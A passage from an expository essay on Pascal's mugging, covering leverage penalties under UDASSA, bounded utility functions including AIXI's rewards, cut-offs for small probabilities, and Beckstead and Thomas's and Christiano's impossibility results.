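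Finney suspects that observers like us get most of their weight from programs with two parts. The first part creates a universe, and the second picks out an observer. Both parts can be short compared with a program that has all the observer's information written into it.

The second part produces something close to a leverage penalty. Short descriptions are scarce, so in a world of N people, fewer than one in a thousand can be located with a description more than ten bits shorter than log₂ N. No one's location takes much more than log₂ N bits to describe, because a program can always number the people and give that person's number. Locating a typical person therefore takes about log₂ N bits, which multiplies the probability by about 1/N. Locating one life-century among 10^80 takes about 266 bits. LessWrong's page *UDASSA* makes the more general point that the probability UDASSA gives an observer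 can be lower than another rule's only by a factor that depends on how complicated that rule is.

This also answers a commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* who asked whether bystanders who overhear the mugger can believe him, since they have no influence over the 3↑↑↑3 lives. They should doubt him almost as much as the agent does, because standing in that street is almost as rare as being the person he speaks to. If a hundred people are there, the prior probability of being one of them is only a hundred times that of being the agent. The bystanders therefore can't conclude that the agent should pay when the agent can't.

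### A decisive place with a short description

But the decisive person isn't typical. In a numbered row of 10^80 people, locating most of them takes about 266 bits, while locating the first takes only a few. "The person whose choice decides everyone else's fate" may be nearly as easy to locate. A program could replay the world with each person's choices changed and select whoever makes the largest difference. It would need definitions of a person and a choice, which might take millions of bits, but the same definitions would work for every N.

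If this search takes d bits, then

P(being the decisive person among N) ≥ 2^−(K(N) + c + d),

up to a constant factor, where c is the mechanism cost. Nothing in the exponent grows like log₂ N. Multiplying by N and letting N run through 3↑↑↑1, 3↑↑↑2, 3↑↑↑3 and so on gives terms that grow without limit. So UDASSA applies the leverage penalty to almost everyone, but may exempt the very people whose influence caused the problem.

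Requiring equal shares closes this gap, but this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from favoring short programs. Equal shares are also impossible among infinitely many people, because equal positive shares would add up to infinity. Weights based on description length can have a finite total, since longer descriptions get smaller weights.

A prior based on description length gives identical people very different weights. If a million people with the same experiences are in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and the room number is the shortest way to locate each of them, the person in room 1 gets a far larger weight than a typical person in a room with a six-digit number. It is hard to see why a room number should affect who you are likely to be. The size of the difference also depends on the reference machine.

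Like the time penalty, the equal rule does not protect an agent that is even slightly unsure of it. If the agent assigns any fixed nonzero probability to the possibility that a short description can locate the decisive person, the sum still diverges.

Dai later abandoned UDASSA. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he called it flawed but useful as a stepping stone to a more general theory of rationality. One worry in that discussion was that an AI programmed with UDASSA could never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever it observed. Rice's page reports that Dai replaced it with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that is best as judged before seeing any evidence. The agent no longer needs to ask where in the world it is, but this also removes the 1/N factor that came from asking.

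### Stakes that are not other people

Hanson's argument compares the agent with the people it might affect. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that the mugger could instead offer 3↑↑↑3 years of satisfaction, or promise to create 3↑↑↑3 people.

The new people exist only if the agent pays. If it refuses, the population stays small, and a position of influence in it isn't rare. A penalty based on the people who actually exist would therefore depend on the agent's decision, but the agent needs to know how likely the mugger is to be honest before it decides. So the penalty has to count everyone who would exist under any available choice. The physicist's case requires this too, since the googolplex descendants exist only if humanity survives.

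For an extremely long life, we can count moments instead of people, as Finney's version does. A moment chosen at random from 3↑↑↑3 years is very unlikely to be the moment of decision. Yudkowsky extends the argument to the nodes of a causal graph, which are events linked by cause and effect. In a finite graph, at most about 100/N of the nodes can have a unique influence over N others. How much this protects the agent depends on what the agent values.

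| What is at stake | Penalty from counting people | From counting moments of experience | From counting causal nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N other lives | about 1/N | about 1/N or less | about 1/N or less |
| N years of the agent's own life | none | about 1/N or less | about 1/N or less |
| N beautiful objects that nobody sees | none | none | about 1/N or less |
| One brief experience worth N units | none | none | none |

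Counting nodes covers the most cases, but it treats you as a random draw from all events, most of which are nothing like a person. Finney's principle has a similar problem, since it seems to suggest that you might have been a table or the number 3. He answers that we should compare ourselves only with things of similar nature and complexity. This restriction is reasonable for explaining why you are a person, but it excludes the unseen objects from the count, which removes the penalty on an agent that cares about such objects.

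If a single experience can be worth 3↑↑↑3 units without lasting longer or involving more events, as in the last row, there is nothing extra to count. The agent's position is then no rarer than usual, so only the complexity penalty remains.

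## Bounded utilities and cut-offs for small probabilities

If utility has a limit, no single experience can be worth 3↑↑↑3 units, and the agent doesn't have to change any probabilities. Suppose that no outcome has a utility above B or below −B. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so

|EU| ≤ Σ P(x) · |U(x)| ≤ B · Σ P(x) ≤ B.

If the absolute value of an agent's utility never exceeds B, ignoring hypotheses with a total probability of ε changes its expected utility by at most εB. If the agent then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the change is at most 2εB. These limits hold for every prior, however heavy its tail. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility may be the simplest way to avoid the conclusion of his theorem.

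### How large the bound is

If utility is bounded by B, the mugger can still offer something worth nearly B. If his story takes b bits to describe, its probability is about 2^−b, so paying is the better choice when B is greater than the price times 2^b. Naming a larger number doesn't help him once his offer is close to the bound.

Suppose saving one life is worth one unit of utility, or ten million dollars, so five dollars is worth 5 × 10^−7 units. For the 154-bit story from the discussion of leverage, the agent pays the five dollars if the utility bound B is above about 10^40.

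| Bound B | Most the 154-bit offer can be worth | Bits a story needs before the agent refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^10, slightly more than the number of people alive | 4 × 10^−37 | 55 |
| 10^100 | 4 × 10^53 | 354 |
| a googolplex | almost a googolplex | about 3.3 × 10^100 |

With the modest bound, the agent keeps its money. With the vast ones, its expected utility is finite, but it still pays unless an equally far-fetched reason to refuse outweighs the offer. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant said that a designer could essentially prevent the mugging by giving an agent a bounded utility function. Another replied that the bounds are arbitrary and that the mugging still works if they are wide enough.

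If someone maximizes expected utility, gives the mugger's story a probability of 2^−154 and would refuse any offer, the same calculation implies that no offer is worth more than about 10^40 lives on their utility function.

### What happens near the bound

One simple bounded utility for saving N lives is

U(N) = BN / (N + B).

When N is much smaller than B, the utility of saving N lives is almost exactly N. With B equal to 10^10, saving a thousand lives is worth just under 1,000 units. Saving 10^20 lives is worth one unit less than the maximum, so saving more lives, however many, adds at most one unit. An agent that could save 10^20 lives for certain would not accept a one-in-ten-billion risk of saving nobody to save 3↑↑↑3 lives instead.

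Some implications of bounded utility are easy to accept. A thousand friends are not a hundred times as good as ten, and many people would not give up a near-certain trillion years of happiness for everyone for a 10^−100 chance of something longer. But saving a life seems to matter just as much to the person saved, no matter how many others are safe. One LessWrong commenter quotes a passage that makes this objection: "The utility function is not up for grabs."

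The bound also affects choices in which no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider someone for whom the utility of 10^10 extra years of happy life is extremely close to the upper bound. A coin toss will bring this person either 10^10 happy years or an hour of misery. They would turn down an increase to 10^80 happy years if it added one second to the misery.

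Bounded utility has worse implications for losses than for gains. Suppose deaths count in the same way as lives saved, with a minus sign. In one option, 10^20 people die if a coin lands heads and two people die if it lands tails. In the other, 3↑↑↑3 people die on heads and nobody dies on tails. The agent prefers the second option, because the extra deaths on heads lower utility by only one unit, while the two deaths on tails lower it by two. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of a lower bound, since additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

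### AIXI's rewards

Hutter's agent AIXI has a utility that is bounded by construction. At each step t it receives a reward r_t, which it multiplies by a discount weight γ_t, and it maximizes the expected value of

γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the discount weights have a finite sum. No future can then be worth more than that sum. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions, these assumptions also guarantee that an optimal policy exists in every environment. Both limits are needed because unlimited rewards can grow faster than any discount shrinks them, as de Blanc's theorem showed, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity without discounting.

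The range from 0 to 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to each, leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as the environment never stops responding. The decision depends on how much reward the agent would give up by accepting the mugger's offer, as a share of all the reward it could still receive.

The next step's share of the total weight depends on the discount, and it is smaller for a more patient agent, which makes that agent easier to mug. Suppose paying lowers the next reward by 0.01. If the weights halve at every step, the next step carries half of the total weight, and AIXI refuses any story with a probability below 0.01, which corresponds to about seven bits. If the weights take a million steps to halve, the next step carries only 7 × 10^−7 of the total, and AIXI refuses only stories with a probability below about 7 × 10^−9,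 or about 27 bits.

AIXI would consider a threat against 3↑↑↑3 people only as evidence about its own rewards. Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to other goals, but its utility is still bounded because they require the utility function to be continuous.

To see why, suppose the extended agent's utility had no upper limit. There are finitely many possible first steps, so at least one of them has continuations with arbitrarily high utility. The same is true of some second step after it, and so on. Following these steps forever gives an infinite history, and every finite beginning of it has continuations with arbitrarily high utility. But because the utility is continuous, some finite beginning of that history must fix it to within one unit, which is a contradiction. (Mathematicians call a space of histories with finitely many options at each step compact.) A utility that simply counts the lives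 saved over an endless history isn't continuous, because after any beginning the count can still rise by any amount. The extended agent can care about saving lives, but the utility it assigns to them must have an upper limit.

Bounding the utility function doesn't determine how to handle the probability of programs that stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter describe one approach that treats the end of the output as the agent's death, and another that treats it as ignorance about what comes next and assumes the worst continuation.

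In their example, a safe action brings a reward of 1, while a risky one brings a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1. If an ending is read as death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it is read as ignorance of what follows, the worst continuation still brings a reward of 1 per step, so always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy. If utilities lie between 0 and B and the missing probability is q, the values under the two readings differ by at most qB.

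### Ignoring small probabilities

The other remedy changes the decision rule. In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2^n with probability 2^−n for each positive integer n, so each possible payoff adds one unit to the expected value, and the total is infinite. If we ignore probabilities below one in 10,000, only 13 payoffs remain, and the gamble is worth about 13 units.

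Bradley Monton revived the rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting. He argues that in some situations, people who maximize expected utility will almost certainly end up poor and near death for no good reason. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen lists some proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day. Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Monton suggests one in two quadrillion, but thinks the threshold can reasonably vary from person to person.

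Suppose an agent with a universal prior ignores every outcome whose probability is below 2^−k. At most 2^k outcomes remain, since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so expected utility is finite even if utility is unbounded. But every number that a self-delimiting program of k bits can print also remains, so the payoffs can be as large as the largest of these numbers, Andreev's busy beaver value BP(k).

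A cut-off at 2^−60 doesn't remove a bare 3↑↑↑3, whose probability on Tromp's machine is at least 2^−54. A cut-off high enough to remove it would also remove most ordinary numbers of 18 digits or more. Monton's threshold is 5 × 10^−16, and the lower bound for the number that exceeds Graham's number is 2^−51, or 4.4 × 10^−16. If the true probability is close to that bound, changing the reference machine by one bit could affect whether Monton's threshold removes the number.

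The mugger's story has to describe a world as well as a number. At 154 bits, the story has a probability well below the 2^−60 cut-off, so an agent using the cut-off would keep its money. But if the agent applied the cut-off to its prior, it would also discard every realistic theory of physics, because Tromp's compressed universal program alone takes 425 bits. The agent therefore has to apply the cut-off to its probabilities after updating on the evidence.

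Ignoring probabilities below a threshold works against the mugger as long as the evidence for his honesty is weak. The probability that he is honest has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the number he names. If the probability is below the threshold, the agent can ignore him whatever number he names. If a little more evidence moves it just above the threshold, all 3↑↑↑3 lives count. Beckstead and Thomas note that, across the threshold, a slightly smaller risk matters infinitely more than a larger payoff. For example, creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

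The agent also has no general way to find out which outcomes to ignore, because programs that are still running might later raise an outcome's probability above the threshold.

### How finely to divide the possibilities

A cut-off also needs a rule for what counts as one possibility. Kosonen mentions Ord's estimate of a one-in-30 risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years. If we spread this risk evenly over the century and treat each hour as a separate outcome, each outcome has a probability of about 4 × 10^−8, below the thresholds of Buffon and Condorcet. With intervals shorter than about 47 microseconds, each probability is also below Monton's threshold. An agent could then ignore the entire risk because of how it had divided up time. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes further problems with ignoring improbable states.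 The agent is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if it ignores both, and it won't take any bet on a state it has excluded, whatever the odds.

One repair to the cut-off is to treat outcomes with the same utility as the same outcome. This isn't enough if every extra second of civilization adds a little utility. It also fails for a perfectly sharp dart, which has zero probability of hitting any particular point on a board. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) makes the related argument that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable, but none should be ignored. The agent therefore needs a way to tell these cases from the mugger's, and on one horn of the dilemma, the method brings back the extreme choices the cut-off was supposed to prevent.

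Another version, state discounting, ignores the situations in which an agent's own action would make a difference, if they are improbable enough. Kosonen objects with an example in which many defense systems each have a tiny chance of hitting an asteroid. If 100,000 systems each have a one-in-20,000 chance and all of them fire, the chance of at least one hit is over 99 percent. But with Buffon's threshold, each operator would ignore the chance of making a difference and would not fire, to save the cost.

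Tail discounting avoids the problem of division. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to a total probability of ε, except to break ties. Their total probability doesn't depend on how finely we describe them. But with a universal prior over payoffs and ε equal to 2^−k, the largest payoff that still counts is exactly BP′(k), the point at which the tail mass falls below 2^−k. Up to a constant shift in k, this is at least as large as BP(k), the largest payoff that remains when the agent judges each number separately. Kosonen adds that a series of trades can lead someone who follows this rule to pay for something they could have kept for free.

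### The devil's tickets

Bounds and cut-offs both stop an agent from pursuing ever larger payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas show why it is hard to say where it should stop. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and makes it only 0.1 percent less likely. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years, with about two chances in 10^22 of getting them.

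Of the agents discussed here, the first values N years at BN/(N + B), where B = 10^10, and the others value every year equally.

| Agent | Trades accepted | Final ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded utility | 13 | 10^13 years, with probability 0.987 |
| Ignores chances below one in 10,000 | 9,205 | 10^9,205 years, with just over one chance in 10,000 |
| Ignores chances below one in two quadrillion | 35,214 | 10^35,214 years, with just over one chance in two quadrillion |
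| No bound or cut-off | 50,000 | 10^50,000 years, with about two chances in 10^22 |

Only the agent with bounded utility is likely to survive the night. The agents with cut-offs still take long shots, and no threshold seems to exclude all the objectionable ones without also excluding acceptable ones.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features: timidity, recklessness or non-transitivity. A timid ranking sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability. A reckless ranking gives up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A non-transitive ranking can put A above B and B above C without putting A above C. If a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight loss of probability, a сhain of improvements leads from a sure payoff to an arbitrarily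 small chance of a huge one, and transitivity then makes the last gamble better than the first. An agent that maximizes expected utility is timid if its utility has an upper bound and reckless otherwise.

Timidity has drawbacks beyond refusing one of the devil's trades. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it to save 10,000 instead, except that in one of every hundred cases where it works, it saves only 999. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. Each change looks like an obvious improvement. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent may have to judge this no better than the original machine.

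Timid choices can also depend on distant events that nobody can influence. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world's value may already be close to its upper bound, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would then add almost nothing. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't rule out that their ancestors forged them. If the records are true, a benefit to everyone alive is nearly worthless, so an agent with a bounded utility may prefer to help a few people in a way that works only if the records are false.

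Recklessness causes problems even for agents that don't maximize expected utility. A reckless agent values a suitable version of the St Petersburg gamble more than any prize the gamble can yield, so whatever the agent won, it would rather have a fresh gamble. If an infinite payoff is possible, the agent would also give up any finite good for any chance of that payoff, however small, as in Pascal's wager.

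### Preferences that contradict themselves

Christiano (2022), in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, turns the problem with recklessness into a short proof that doesn't assume a utility function. Let x₀ be some ordinary outcome, and let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be better and better outcomes, each more than twice as far above x₀ as the one before. An even chance of x₀ or the next outcome in the list is then always better than the current outcome for certain. Consider the lottery

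L = ½ x₀ + ¼ x₁ + ⅛ x₂ + 1/16 x₃ + …,

where the fractions are probabilities. Replace each prize with an even chance of x₀ or the next prize. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than L. But in the new lottery, the chance of x₀ is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + …, which is ½, the chance of x₁ is ¼, the chance of x₂ is ⅛, and so on. This is L again, so L is better than itself.

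The proof relies on the dominance principle that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole. An agent could avoid the contradiction by refusing to compare infinitely good lotteries, but it would then have no reason to prefer such a lottery with an extra dollar added to every prize over the original.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, it is enough to assume the weaker principle that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than x₀ is itself better than x₀. Suppose the prizes alternate between good and bad, starting with a good one, each more than twice as far from x₀ as the last, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, …. If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the bad prize outweighs the good one in every pair, so the lottery is worse than x₀. If we instead leave the first prize by itself and pair the second with the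 third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part is better than x₀, so the lottery is better than x₀. The same regrouping undermined exact cancellation, but here it doesn't depend on adding up numbers.

Christiano considers bounded utilities by far the easiest solution, though he doubts that people are free to reject preferences they actually have. He finds ignoring small probabilities much less appealing, because it violates dominance even for finite lotteries. When an agent mixes several lotteries, the probabilities of some outcomes can fall below the cut-off, and its preference may reverse. For someone committed to unbounded utilities, he suggests giving up preferences over lotteries and finding another way to represent uncertainty.

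Several commenters proposed restricting the lotteries instead. If each lottery had only finitely many outcomes, neither proof would work. Christiano replies that a person may face infinitely many possible decisions, so their parents' choices about how to raise them already had infinitely many possible results. A milder restriction allows only those infinite lotteries whose expected utilities converge, which rules out combining a universal prior with an unbounded computable utility.
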